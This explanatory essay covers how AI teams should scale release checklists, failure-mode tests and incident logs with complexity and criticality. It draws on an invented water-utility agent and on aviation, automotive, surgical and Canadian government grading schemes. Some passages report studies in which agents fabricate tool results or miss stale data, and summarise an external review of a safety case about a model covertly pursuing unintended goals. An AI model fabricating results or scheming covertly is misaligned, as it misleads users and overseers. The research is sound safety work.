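# How AI safety practices and incident logs should grow with system complexity and criticality

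## The basic safety practices of a small AI team

Teams that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems use safety practices to keep failures from reaching users and to learn from the failures that do. A small team often begins with a checklist for each release, a few tests in which the team causes failures on purpose, and an incident log. Pilots, military engineers and hospital staff used such practices long before AI teams did, and much of the evidence about what these practices catch still comes from their fields.

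In an invented example, five people run a company that builds an AI agent for a regional water utility. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model, a system trained on large amounts of text, to work through a task in steps. It calls on other software, its tools, to get information or to act. The company's agent starts with one tool, which queries the database of maintenance tickets. Each morning the agent summarises the open tickets for the planner who sends out the repair crews.

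### The checklist

A safety checklist is a list of actions used to verify that each one has been done. Kwong, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Design approaches for developing quality checklists in healthcare organizations*, trace the wide use of checklists to a 1935 aircraft crash. Two expert pilots died because nobody had released the gust lock, a device that holds the control surfaces still while the aircraft is on the ground. Boeing responded with written lists for its pilots.

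The company's list for each new release could be as short as this:

1. Which versions of the model, the instructions and the code are going out, and how does the team return to the previous ones?
2. What can the agent read and change, and does the task need all of it?
3. Did this exact version pass every failure test?
4. Is the system recording its own activity, and who reads the incident log each week?
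5. Who checks the summaries before anyone acts on them, and who can switch the agent off?

Third Bit's *Checklists*, a chapter of exercises for software teams, recommends writing one sentence of evidence for each "yes" answer to questions like these. For the question about previous versions, that might be "Restored version 0.8 on the test machine on Monday; it took four minutes." *Medical physics practice guideline 4.b* (Conroy, Faught and colleagues, 2023), which covers checklists in radiotherapy and medical imaging, adds that a check for errors in finished work is most effective when the person who did the work takes no part in the check. In a company of five, colleagues can do this by checking each other's work.

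Conroy and colleagues distinguish slips and omissions from mistakes. Slips and omissions come from distraction, exhaustion or the limits of memory, while mistakes come from inexperience, poor judgement or a misread situation. Checklists help prevent slips and omissions. But Conroy and colleagues warn that a completed list can create the illusion that all is well, and staff who face too many lists tire of them, which is a reason to prefer five questions to fifty. Someone at the company also has to test how its agent behaves when the ticket database goes down, because no checklist can show that.

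### Failure-mode tests

*FMEA*, an overview by the American Society for Quality (ASQ), defines a failure mode as a way in which something might fail. The US military developed failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) in the 1940s as a method for listing failure modes and studying the effects of each. In failure-mode testing, the team goes further than analysis. It lists the ways its system can fail, then causes those failures and observes what happens.

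With an agent that uses tools, the easy way to do this is to put a small program between the agent and a tool and change what comes back. Mazumder and Lia (2026), in *AgentCheck*, built an open-source workbench for the purpose. It records a normal run, then repeats the run with every tool response held the same except one, so that a difference in the agent's behaviour comes from the altered response. Their library covers twelve kinds of fault. Three of them suit the ticket summariser, with pass rules adapted from theirs:

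| What the team makes the database do | What counts as a pass |
|---|---|
| Give no answer before the time limit | The summary states that the tickets were unavailable, and invents none |
| Return last week's tickets, with last week's dates | The summary states how old the tickets are |
| Return an empty list and no error message | The summary states that no data arrived, not that there are no open faults |

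An agent that handles timeouts may well fail on stale data or empty results. Mazumder and Lia ran ten scenarios for each kind of fault on five agent configurations, which on average passed 8.6 of the ten timeout scenarios but only 5.0 of the stale-data scenarios and 4.2 of the empty-result scenarios. A timeout produces an error message, while stale data looks like any other data. Automatic retries raised the weakest agent's pass rate on timeouts from three in ten to ten in ten, but its pass rate on stale data stayed at three or four in ten whatever the researchers tried.

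They wrote the stale-data and empty-result scenarios themselves and treat the pattern as a hypothesis, but a separate experiment supports it. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, ran six models through 1,920 trials on 24 tasks. Agents treated an explicit error as a problem in 91.3% of trials and a plausible wrong value in 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where nothing was wrong, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they detected wrong values. An extra instruction to check each tool result made no difference. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that agents sometimes made up results even when they received an error message.

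The models in these experiments, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4.1 mini, are well behind the best of late 2026, and stronger models may do better. The company must run the tests to know whether its own agent does, and it should run each one several times. In Kraishan's trials, two runs of the same task without a fault ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time, so passing a test once is weak evidence.

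### The incident log

A team can test only for the failures it thinks of. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, Gilmore and Rowbottom (2021) studied a lung radiotherapy service at a British hospital, where a team of seven had listed 36 failure modes. They compared the list with 38 events that staff had reported over two years, nearly all of them near misses or minor departures from procedure. Thirteen of the events matched nothing on the list. These included six delays, three problems with appointment times, and a technical fault that the manufacturer considered unpredictable. The team already knew the service well, so a company with a new product will probably miss more.

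*Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* contains a similar comparison for two antibiotics. Of the 22 reported incidents, 13 were of a type that hospital teams had foreseen. Seven of the other nine were omitted doses, and checklists are meant to prevent omissions.

An incident log is a record of incidents and near misses, with their causes and fixes. An incident is an event in which the system caused harm or broke a limit that the team had set for it. A near miss is an event that could easily have become an incident but did not. Official definitions of an incident differ. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, counts only events that lead to harm, and calls an event that could plausibly lead to harm an "AI hazard" (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*). Engineers more often use "hazard" to mean a state of the system, such as a disabled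 alarm, that can lead to harm under some conditions. The US standards agency NIST has a broader definition for computer security, which includes imminent threats and breaches of an organisation's own policies (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026) proposes separating attacks on an AI system from harm through its misuse or malfunction.

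A young company will have few harmful events and, with luck, none. If it logs only harm, its log may stay empty until somebody gets hurt. A complete entry for a near miss might look like this, invented like the company:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Number and class | 7, near miss (malfunction) |
| Time | 14 October: summary sent 07:40, error noticed 08:15 |
| Noticed by | Shift supervisor at the utility, who phoned the company |
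| What happened | The summary read "Pump 3: seal replaced, no open faults." The agent had merged tickets from two stations that each have a Pump 3. The second pump was still leaking. |
| Effect | None. The planner was about to cancel the repair visit, but the supervisor had seen the leak the evening before. |
| Versions | Summariser 0.9, instructions 14, ticket query 2; exact model name in the release record |
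| Cause | Pump numbers repeat from station to station. Nobody at the company knew this, and the instructions did not mention stations. |
| Fix | Every line of the summary now gives station and pump. Released 15 October. |
| Follow-up | New failure test: two stations, same pump number. Checklist question 5 now also covers cancelled visits: the planner opens the original ticket first. |
| Owner and status | Lead engineer; closed 22 October after a week without a repeat |
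| Evidence | Event log for 14 October, 07:38 to 07:41, copied to the incident folder |

The event log in the bottom row is a different kind of record because software writes it automatically. It holds what the system received, did and produced. Ezell and colleagues, who call it an "activity log", want it to include the prompts, tool responses, and the model's written reasoning and actions, all with timestamps and identifiers. Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require systems that the Act classes as high-risk to allow automatic recording of events over their whole lifetime, from December 2027 or August 2028 depending on the category.

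A team needs both records. The event log for 14 October contains the two tickets and the merged line, but it does not mark the line as wrong or include the planner's near-cancellation. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues more generally that many serious failures come from breakdowns in delegation and oversight between people and AI, which logs of inputs, outputs and tool calls miss. But without the event log, the lead engineer would have had to guess at the cause.

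The incident log is also incomplete, since it holds only what somebody noticed and reported, and only after it happened. Its value depends on how the team uses the reports. At the clinic in *Improving the safety of radiotherapy treatment processes via incident‐driven FMEA feedback loops*, a safety officer compared incoming reports with the existing failure modes to see whether they described anything new. Gilmore and Rowbottom then added four failure modes to their list. The company can make the same comparison in a few minutes a week.

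### Complexity and criticality

A system's complexity and criticality determine how much its team needs to do beyond these basic practices. Complexity is how many parts the system has, how they interact, and how hard its behaviour is to predict from them. An agent has parts besides its model, and a full description of one may have to cover its memory, tools, permissions, accessible data and connections to other agents, according to *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a study of security incident reporting. Criticality is how bad the worst plausible result of a failure is, given who and what depends on the system.

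A system's complexity and criticality vary independently. A ten-line script can control a pump, starting it when the water in a tank falls below two metres and stopping it when the water passes four. Anyone can read the script and predict what it will do. But if the level sensor sticks at 4.1 metres, the pump stays off, the tank drains, and the houses it serves lose their water. *OpenMic* (Wu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a much more complex system, which writes stand-up comedy in Chinese. Five core agents profile the audience, plan the routine, write the jokes, mark the pauses and judge the result. Two more select material from a joke collection, and rejected drafts go back for revision. Nobody could predict the routine from the parts, but the worst plausible result is that an audience hears a few minutes of tasteless jokes.

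Failures are harder to find in a complex system, and those a team misses do more harm in a critical one. A team that looks only at complexity will approve the pump script with little scrutiny. Criticality can also rise while the code stays the same. If the planner stops opening tickets and sends out crews based on the summary alone, the summariser becomes more critical, but a release checklist won't catch the change because there was no new release.

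Several industries have schemes that grade systems by properties like these and set the rigour to match. Rigour is how thorough, well documented and independently checked the safety work is. It differs from formal process, which means written, compulsory safety steps that are recorded each time and approved by a named person. The company's five questions are in writing, but they are not formal as long as an engineer can skip them. They would become formal if the head of engineering had to sign the dated answers before any release. A signature adds no rigour by itself, because a manager can sign a form without reading it. Two engineers can also test an agent thoroughly without writing anything down.

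### From maintenance tickets to pump settings

The invented company's product grows in three stages. Stage A is the ticket summariser, and real utilities have reached it. The American Water Works Association's *An AI series* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of employees at the utility DC Water use AI tools, including agents, for repetitive administrative or summary tasks.

At stage B, several agents share the work. One reads sensor alarms and new tickets, another looks up spare parts, and a third opens work orders in the utility's maintenance software. A wrong order can now send a crew to the wrong station while a real fault goes unrepaired. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, has published a similar design in which an agent creates tickets and alerts staff when sensor readings look abnormal. The design shows what utilities can buy, but because AWS sells the components, it isn't evidence of how well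 the system works.

At stage C the system changes pump settings. A column in Water Online (2026), a trade publication, likens such an agent to an experienced operator who notices a vibrating pump, orders the part and adjusts the flow to compensate. David Torres, a product manager at the water software supplier Xylem Vue, cautioned in Water Today that "not all decisions should be automated and fully delegated to these systems". The sector still has little shared guidance. An industry guide to where agents have worked and where to avoid them is due in January 2027, according to Water Online's *SWAN Agentic AI Guidebook* notice.

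Going from stage A to stage B mostly adds complexity. Going from stage B to stage C may take only one new tool and a few dozen lines of code, but it gives the system control over a critical service, whose interruption endangers life, health, safety or the economy. The size of a code change is therefore a poor guide to how much the safety work should grow. How should the checklist, the failure tests and the incident log change between stage A and stage C? Engineers disagree about whether early process protects a young team or hinders it. When should the company have moved to formal process?

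## How complexity and criticality set the rigour a system needs

Software developers argued about how much process a project needs long before anyone built an AI agent. Cockburn (2000), in *Selecting a Project's Methodology*, proposed choosing it from a grid. The horizontal axis is the number of people on the project, in seven columns from 1–6 to 501–1,000. The vertical axis is the worst loss that an undetected defect could cause, in four zones:

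- Comfort: people do more work by hand, or phone each other to repair a mistake.
- Discretionary money: the loss hurts, but the organisation can bear it. Most invoicing systems belong here.
- Essential money: the loss has an effect like bankruptcy.
- Life: people will probably die.

For example, cell D40 covers projects of 21 to 40 people whose software could cause a loss of discretionary money, and cell L6 covers projects of up to six people whose software could kill.

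Four principles support the grid. First, a larger group needs a larger methodology, because a methodology's main purpose is to coordinate people. Cockburn uses the word to mean everything about how a team works. Second, a more critical system needs more publicly visible correctness. Third, a relatively small increase in process adds a relatively large amount to a project's cost. Fourth, people communicate best face to face, so a team in one room can replace some of its documents with conversation.

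Cockburn's principle about cost is why he did not recommend heavy process for everyone. Coordinating takes time and breaks people's concentration, and somebody has to keep every extra document up to date. Slower work then requires more people, who need more coordination. Cockburn gave no figure for this cost. In one of his examples, 26 people at Chrysler failed to deliver a system, then eight of them started again with a much lighter method and finished in a year. But the eight had also learned from the failed attempt, so the example doesn't show how much the lighter method helped. Cockburn's principles come from a few dozen project interviews and his own consulting, without any controlled comparison.

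At Norway's central bank, Cockburn found projects across the grid. Thirty-five people were making sure the banking system would keep working after 1 January 2000, which put them in the essential-money zone. Another project had one programmer building a tool for ordering dinner from the cafeteria, and its only controls were conversations with its users.

Another project, which collected and checked every transaction between Norwegian banks, was regraded twice. In November 1997 the bank described it as 15 weeks of work for three people, with the design mostly complete. Cockburn graded it D4 and suggested that the team work together casually. When he reviewed the plan with the developers, he found that they had estimated only part of the task. The full estimate was 130 weeks, the design had new requirements for response time and failure handling, and the team worked in two cities. He regraded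 it E5 and added a milestone plan, incremental delivery, weekly meetings and monthly reports. In February 1998 the team lost two senior developers, found a flaw in the design for recovering from failures, and grew to ten people, most of them new to the field. At the new grade, E15, everyone got smaller milestones, a test simulator, and more phone calls and train trips, but no additional paperwork. The team delivered in December, on the schedule it had set in March.

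The D4 grade was too low largely because it relied on the bank's own description of the project. A team that grades its system only once, at the start, does so when it knows the least about the system.

### Complexity that a head count misses

If the invented company stays at five people from stage A to stage C, it remains in the left-hand column of Cockburn's grid, even though its product grows from one agent that reads a database into several agents that change pump settings. Head count is a fair substitute for complexity when the main difficulty is coordinating people. In an AI system, complexity also comes from the tools, the agent's freedom to act without approval, and agents responding to each other's output.

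Little (2005), in *Context-Adaptive Agility*, described a broader measure from Landmark Graphics, a maker of software for oil and gas exploration. Teams there scored six attributes from 1 to 10: team size, mission criticality, team location, team capacity (experience, and time spent working together), gaps in the developers' knowledge of the customer's field, and dependencies on other projects or suppliers. A formula combined the six scores *x*:

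$$\text{Complexity} = 2^{\,\log_{10} x_1 + \log_{10} x_2 + \dots + \log_{10} x_6}$$

This turns each score into a factor between 1 and 2 and multiplies the factors. The complexity is 1 if all six scores are 1, and 64 if all six are 10.

At stage A the company might score 3 for a team of five, 3 for mission criticality (a small group of users), 1 for a shared room, 3 for a new team of experts, 5 for its knowledge gaps (nobody knew that pump numbers repeat) and 3 for its dependencies. The result is 6.1. At stage C, mission criticality rises to 10 and dependencies to perhaps 7, and the result is 11.3. A failure can now cut off a town's water, but the score has less than doubled and is still below a fifth of the maximum. Four of the six attributes describe the team, which has not changed, and only the dependencies have much to do with how the system is built. Because the scores are multiplied,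 low scores for a small team in one room can also offset a high score for criticality. A company that borrows Little's attributes should therefore remove criticality from the list and grade it separately.

Little's way of using the scores is more helpful than the formula. Every Landmark project followed a small core of practices, and teams added others to suit their difficulties. Projects with an uncertain market or technology added short work cycles, daily meetings and automated tests. Complex projects added written interface definitions, stricter management of requirements and detailed plans. About 60% of projects needed only the core. Landmark had tried several times to launch products that were both highly complex and highly uncertain from the start, and none had succeeded. Its successful products of that kind had all started simpler. This is only one company's record, but it is a reason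 to start with a ticket summariser rather than pump control.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the sociologist Charles Perrow distinguished two properties of systems. A system has interactive complexity when its parts can affect each other in ways that nobody planned and that operators cannot see or understand in time. It has tight coupling when its steps have so little slack between them that a failure spreads before anyone can intervene. A university is complex but loosely coupled, since a muddle in one department can last for months without stopping the others. A dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant has both properties, and Perrow argued that serious accidents in such systems are inevitable. Extra safety devices may not help, because they add more interactions.

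The water example illustrates both properties. Stage A has one agent and one database, so only one pair of components can affect each other. Stage B has three agents and four sources or tools (alarms, tickets, spare parts and work orders), and these seven components can form up to 21 pairs. If the first agent misreads an alarm, the parts request and the work order will agree because both repeat the error. But stage B is still loosely coupled, because a crew needs an hour to reach the station and can see on arrival that the pump is running.

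Stage C has less slack because pumps respond to a new setting within minutes, and the water in the tank determines how long the operators have to notice a mistake. An agent that adjusts every station at once can drain several tanks in the same night. Tightly coupled software can fail much faster. When the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code on 1 August 2012, its system sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million.

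Critics, including the sociologist Andrew Hopkins, objected that Perrow never defined complexity or coupling precisely enough to measure them. That is a serious problem for a theory that predicts accidents, but a small team can get by with rougher estimates. It can estimate how many components can affect each other to help decide how widely to test, and how much time passes between a wrong output and the harm to judge whether a person could realistically step in.

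### How industries turn criticality into required work

Cockburn left each team to decide what "more publicly visible correctness" means. Industries whose products can kill people have written definitions, and the car industry has one of the clearest methods. Under ISO 26262, its standard for the safety of electronic systems (second edition, 2018), engineers list the hazardous events that a malfunction could cause and rate each one on three scales.

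| Rating | Severity (S) | Exposure (E) | Controllability (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Light or moderate injuries | Very rare situation | At least 99% of drivers could avoid the harm |
| 2 | Severe injuries, survival probable | Less than 1% of operating time | At least 90% could |
| 3 | Fatal, or survival uncertain | 1% to 10% | Fewer than 90% could |
| 4 | (no such rating) | More than 10% | (no such rating) |

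The US road safety agency NHTSA followed the first phase of ISO 26262 to derive safety requirements for a generic lane-centring system, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. If such a system suddenly steered towards oncoming traffic on a fast road, the crash could kill (S3), and few drivers could correct the steering in time (C3). Cars also spend much of their time on such roads (E4). That combination gives automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) D, the highest.

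Lowering any rating by one step lowers the level by one. If the fault can occur only in a situation that makes up 5% of driving time, exposure falls to E3 and the level falls to C. If most drivers could also correct the steering, controllability falls to C2 and the level falls to B. Engineers can get the same answer by adding the three ratings. A total of 10 gives level D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. A lower total needs only the manufacturer's normal quality management.

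Of the three ratings, severity is the closest to criticality. The other two estimate how likely a malfunction is to end in harm, and they can outweigh severity. If a hazard could kill (S3) but arises only in a very rare situation (E1) that most drivers could handle (C2), its ratings add up to 6 and it gets no safety level. That may be reasonable for a car maker with decades of data on roads and drivers. A team with a new kind of AI agent has no such data, so its exposure and controllability ratings are mostly guesses.

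The level then determines which safety work the standard recommends or requires. At ASIL D, for example, it strongly recommends tests showing that each condition in a software decision can change the outcome by itself. It also requires a safety assessment by someone independent of the department that built the system.

IEC 61508, the general standard from which ISO 26262 is derived, assigns one of four safety integrity levels (SILs) to a safety function, such as a switch that stops a pump before its tank overflows. For a function that works continuously, each level sets a range for the rate of dangerous failures. SIL 1 means one dangerous failure every 100,000 to 1 million hours, or roughly 11 to 114 years. Each further level is ten times stricter, so SIL 4 means one every 100 million to 1 billion hours. A function that has to act no more than once a year is rated by how often it fails when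 needed. At SIL 1, it may fail between one time in ten and one time in 100, and at SIL 4, between one time in 10,000 and one time in 100,000.

Engineers can estimate such rates for relays and valves from records of parts that wore out. Software fails when it meets an input that its programmers handled wrongly, not because it wears out, so the standard prescribes software development and testing techniques for each level. The second edition, from 2010, is still in force, and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page gives early 2027 as the expected date of the third. According to Genorma's *IEC 61508-1 ED3* entry, the new edition will clarify how artificial intelligence fits into its scope, but it limits the related requirements to hazard and risk analysis and refers readers elsewhere for more. It probably won't explain how to build a safe agent.

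DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software since 2011, sets a list of objectives for each of five levels instead of counting failures. For some objectives, someone other than the author must do the checking.

| Software level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Of these, checked independently |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: usually the loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 69 | 18 |
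| C | Major: much more work for the crew, possible injuries | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: slightly more work for the crew | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The largest increase in the number of objectives, 36, comes between levels D and C. From C to A, only nine more are added, but the number of independent checks rises from 5 to 30. The extra rigour for the most critical software therefore consists largely of having other people check the work. A team of five that wants to imitate this will have too few people for all the independent checks.

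Canada grades government systems that make or support decisions about people, such as who receives a benefit. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* contains 65 risk questions worth up to 169 points, and the percentage score determines one of four impact levels. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* attaches duties to each level. In its 2023 version, these included:

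| Impact level | Score | Outside experts who review the system | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | None | The system may | No special approval |
| II | 26–50% | At least one | The system may | No special approval |
| III | 51–75% | At least one | A person | The head of the department |
| IV | 76–100% | At least two | A person | The Treasury Board, a cabinet committee |

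The Government of Canada amended the directive in June 2025 to strengthen testing, monitoring and the accountability of senior officials, according to its *Progress on AI in government* page. The consultation draft, *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), kept the duties in the table but proposed that an assistant deputy minister approve systems at levels I and II as well.

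Canada's score adds points for complexity to points for criticality, much as Little's does, so it too can rate a simple system with grave effects too low. The questions about data are worth 55 points, and those about impact are worth 52. A system with the maximum for impact and for type of decision, and nothing for the rest, would score 60 of the 169 points, or 36%. That puts it at level II, where the system may decide alone. No real project would score zero on everything else, but simple systems with grave effects do exist. The aviation levels avoid this problem because they depend only on the worst effect.

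### Grading stages A, B and C

None of these schemes fits the invented company exactly. Canada's directive covers federal departments, and the car industry's severity ratings cover road injuries. But the company can use the car industry's arithmetic with its own severity ratings. For example, S1 could be a delayed repair, S2 a district without water for several hours, and S3 unsafe water or a hospital without supply. Unsafe water is included in S3 because a loss of pressure can draw contaminated groundwater into the pipes.

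| Stage | Worst plausible result | Ratings | Sum | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, planner opens the tickets | The planner cancels a repair that a pump needed | S1, E4, C1 | 6 | None |
| A, planner trusts the summary | The same | S1, E4, C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| B | A crew goes to the wrong station while a district loses pressure | S2, E3, C2 | 7 | ASIL A |
| C, operator confirms each change | Contaminated water enters the pipes | S3, E4, C1 | 8 | ASIL B |
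| C, agent acts alone | The same | S3, E4, C3 | 10 | ASIL D |

The ratings are judgements, and another engineer might move several of them by a step. Still, they quantify the effect of the planner's trust in the summary, which raises stage A by one level. Stage B's level is no higher, although it has up to 21 pairs of interacting components and the summariser has one pair. The ratings don't account for complexity, so the company has to consider it separately.

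Criticality should determine how strong the evidence must be and who checks it, and complexity should determine how many parts and combinations the tests have to cover. Stage B needs broad testing, which the company can do itself. The ten-line pump script from the earlier example needs few tests, but somebody other than its author should check them.

At stage C the level depends mostly on the operator. It drops from D to B only if the operator reliably catches bad settings, but the saving would tempt any small company to assume that they do.

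### When developers grade their own systems

The organisation that builds or runs a system usually also grades its complexity and criticality. Cockburn noticed that managers sometimes exaggerate a project's size and criticality, for prestige or to protect their careers. A company with a product to sell has an incentive to understate them, since a lower grade means less work and an earlier release.

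Some rules make a low grade easier to reach. Canadian departments fill in their own questionnaires, and when they don't know the answer to a question they must choose the option with the lowest score, which lowers the grade if the question is about risk. A department that scores at least 80% on the 41 questions about its safeguards also has its risk score reduced by 15%. A project with 90 risk points would drop from 53% to 45%, and so from level III to level II, where a person doesn't have to make the final decision. Departments must publish their results and repeat the assessment before launch, which discourages cheating. But the duty to consult an outside expert starts only at level II, so a department that wrongly grades a project level I doesn't have to consult the expert who might have noticed the mistake.

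ISO 26262 is stricter on both points. Engineers must rate a hazard as if the system had no built-in safety mechanisms, and someone independent of their department must review the ratings, whatever the resulting level.

The largest AI companies use their own grades, which are thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and promise stronger safeguards once a model reaches them. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) likens these thresholds to safety integrity levels, and notes that safety engineers have long had reservations about those levels too. The same company sets the thresholds, tests the model and interprets the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which treats a model's risk as acceptable if, for example, "we assess" that safeguards have brought it to an appropriate level.

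In April 2026, six outside reviewers published a test of this kind of self-assessment, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026). They examined DeepMind's published safety case, which is an argument, with evidence, that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. The reviewers found no analysis of how critical the system was, so they made their own from the three factors that car engineers use.

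Barrett and colleagues put severity in the highest class because the possible results included attacks on national infrastructure and disruption of Google's services worldwide. Exposure was harder to judge because DeepMind had written that the safety case covered "internal deployment" without saying whether that meant its own staff or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. They considered exposure substantial either way. They could not assume good controllability, since covert behaviour is by definition hard to detect. Such a system would face the strictest requirements in a car or an aircraft, and they concluded that the safety case did not meet those requirements.

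The finding is limited because the reviewers worked mainly from published documents, and DeepMind may have an internal analysis that they never saw. They also judged the safety case by the standard for a release, though they could not tell whether the company had used it to decide on one or had written it as research. They added that the gap reflects the state of the whole field. Even so, six people working only one day a week for three months were able to produce a grade that the published case lacked.

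Boeing's 737 MAX shows how underrating the severity of a failure can lead to weaker safeguards. The aircraft's MCAS function automatically pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing classified an unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below "catastrophic". Under US guidance, a major failure should occur less than once in 100,000 flight hours and a catastrophic one less than once in a billion. The guidance also forbids designs in which a single fault can cause a catastrophe. The lower classification allowed Boeing to let MCAS act on the reading of a single sensor.

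The classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and counteract it within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested pilots' reactions to the movement without the other alarms that a broken sensor would set off. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and had called the result catastrophic. During development, Boeing also increased how far MCAS could move the tail's stabiliser in one activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, but did not change the classification. False sensor readings set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

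The invented company makes the same kind of assumption when it rates the operator who confirms each pump change as C1. That rating means at least 99 operators in 100 would stop a harmful setting, even at four in the morning with several alarms sounding. The company could test this by slipping wrong settings into a simulator and counting how many the utility's operators approve. Until then, it should grade stage C as ASIL D and ask the utility's engineers, who know which pumps supply the hospital, to review the grade.

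## Checklists: from one page to release approval

The invented company's five release questions take a few minutes to answer, which suits a ticket summariser that needs no safety level. At stage C, where the agent changes pump settings, the company will have to show the utility that its answers are true. A longer list may not achieve this, because hospital studies have found that staff often tick boxes for steps they did not carry out, and Google has found that engineers avoid a process they consider too burdensome.

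### How a checklist works

A checklist makes people pause at a fixed moment to confirm steps they already know. For example, surgeons know that many patients need antibiotics before an operation. The World Health Organization's (WHO) surgical checklist has the team confirm aloud that the patient received them within the past hour. The team does this just before the first cut, when a forgotten dose can still be given.

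The designers of that list borrowed their rules from aviation (Weiser, Haynes and colleagues, 2010, *Perspectives in quality*). They chose three natural "pause points": before the anaesthetic, before the first cut, and before the patient leaves the room. They tried to include only "killer items", steps that people often overlook and whose omission can do serious harm. The team had to be able to correct a problem with any item on the spot, and most teams had to be able to finish the list in 60 to 90 seconds. The designers tested each draft with one team and found that steps they had thought obvious were unclear. Hospitals could adapt the list, but the designers discouraged them from removing a safety step unless another process covered it.

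Checklists come in two formats. With a do-confirm list, people work from memory, then stop and confirm that they have done everything. With a read-do list, they carry out each step before reading the next. Daniel Boorman, a flight deck designer at Boeing, recommends setting the pause point before choosing the format, according to Shortform's *1-Page Summary* of Atul Gawande's *The Checklist Manifesto*.

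The company's five questions are a do-confirm list, and the pause point is just before a release, while the old version is still running. The company also needs a read-do list for switching the agent off and restoring the previous version, because engineers will rarely do this, the order of the steps matters, and whoever does it may be working alone at night.

### Two studies of the surgical checklist

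*A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) is the best-known evidence for checklists. It compared the results of operations at eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced the 19-item WHO list. Deaths fell by almost half. Health services adopted the list within months, and Ontario soon required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) then compared operations before and after each hospital adopted its list, and found no significant change in deaths or complications.

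| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8, all volunteers | 101, nearly all in the province |
| Operations before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5%, then 0.8% | 0.71%, then 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0%, then 7.0% | 3.86%, then 3.82% |
| Preparation | Local leader, training, visit from the researchers | Materials available, no compulsory team training |
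| Source of the results | Trained data collectors | Administrative records |

Neither study had a control group, so other changes at the hospitals could have affected both results. Staff at the eight hospitals also knew that researchers were measuring their work, and people often work more carefully under observation. Haynes and colleagues found the same improvement whether or not a data collector stood in the operating room, but the staff knew about the study either way, so they may still have worked more carefully because of it.

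Their data make it harder to tell why complications fell. They tracked six safety steps, such as counting the sponges, and the share of patients who received all six rose from 34% to 57%. But at one hospital the share was already 94% and did not change, so the six steps cannot explain why complications there still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The cause may have been the conversation that the list prompted, the attention from researchers, or chance.

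### Why the results differed

The surgeon Lucian Leape, who wrote an editorial on the Ontario study, thought many teams there had not really used the checklist. Hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations, but nobody audited those reports. The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* quotes Leape's view that people who are required to fill in a form will make sure every box is ticked.

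Later evidence from Denmark makes this plausible. *Does the Surgical Safety Checklist need a co-pilot?* (Møller, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) compared video of 45 operations at a Copenhagen hospital with the patients' records. According to the records, staff had completed 89% of the checklist items, but the video showed 47%. The researchers counted an item only if somebody said it aloud, so staff may have done some of the missing steps silently. However, the purpose of the checklist is to have people say them.

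Leape also blamed the way Ontario introduced the list. In PSNet's *In Conversation With… Lucian Leape, MD* (2015), he contrasted it with a Michigan project to reduce bloodstream infections, in which hospitals spent five months on training and data collection before they began. About 90% of Ontario's hospitals adopted a list without modifying it, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *What's New in the Patient Safety World*. Leape suspected they had skipped the discussions that win staff over.

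Bryce Taylor and three colleagues objected to the study itself in Longwoods' *I want the Safe Surgery Checklist to be used in my operation!* Taylor and one of the others had worked on the 2009 study. They argued that Urbach and colleagues had measured too early, and that thousands of minor operations had hidden any benefit to high-risk patients. The first objection is weak because Haynes and colleagues began measuring in the first week of use, while the Ontario study waited three months and found similar results over longer periods. Urbach and colleagues had also checked higher-risk patients. Among emergency patients, deaths fell from 4.51% to 4.12%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

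The other possibility is that the 2009 study overestimated the benefit. The Ontario figures are compatible with anything from 20% lower odds of death to 3% higher. They fit a modest benefit but not a halving. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a review of 25 studies, also found mixed results. Most likely, the list helps somewhat when teams use it properly, but a mandate mostly produces completed forms. If the invented company makes its five questions compulsory, it will get signatures, but it will need other evidence that anybody did the checks.

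### How Google kept its launch checklist short

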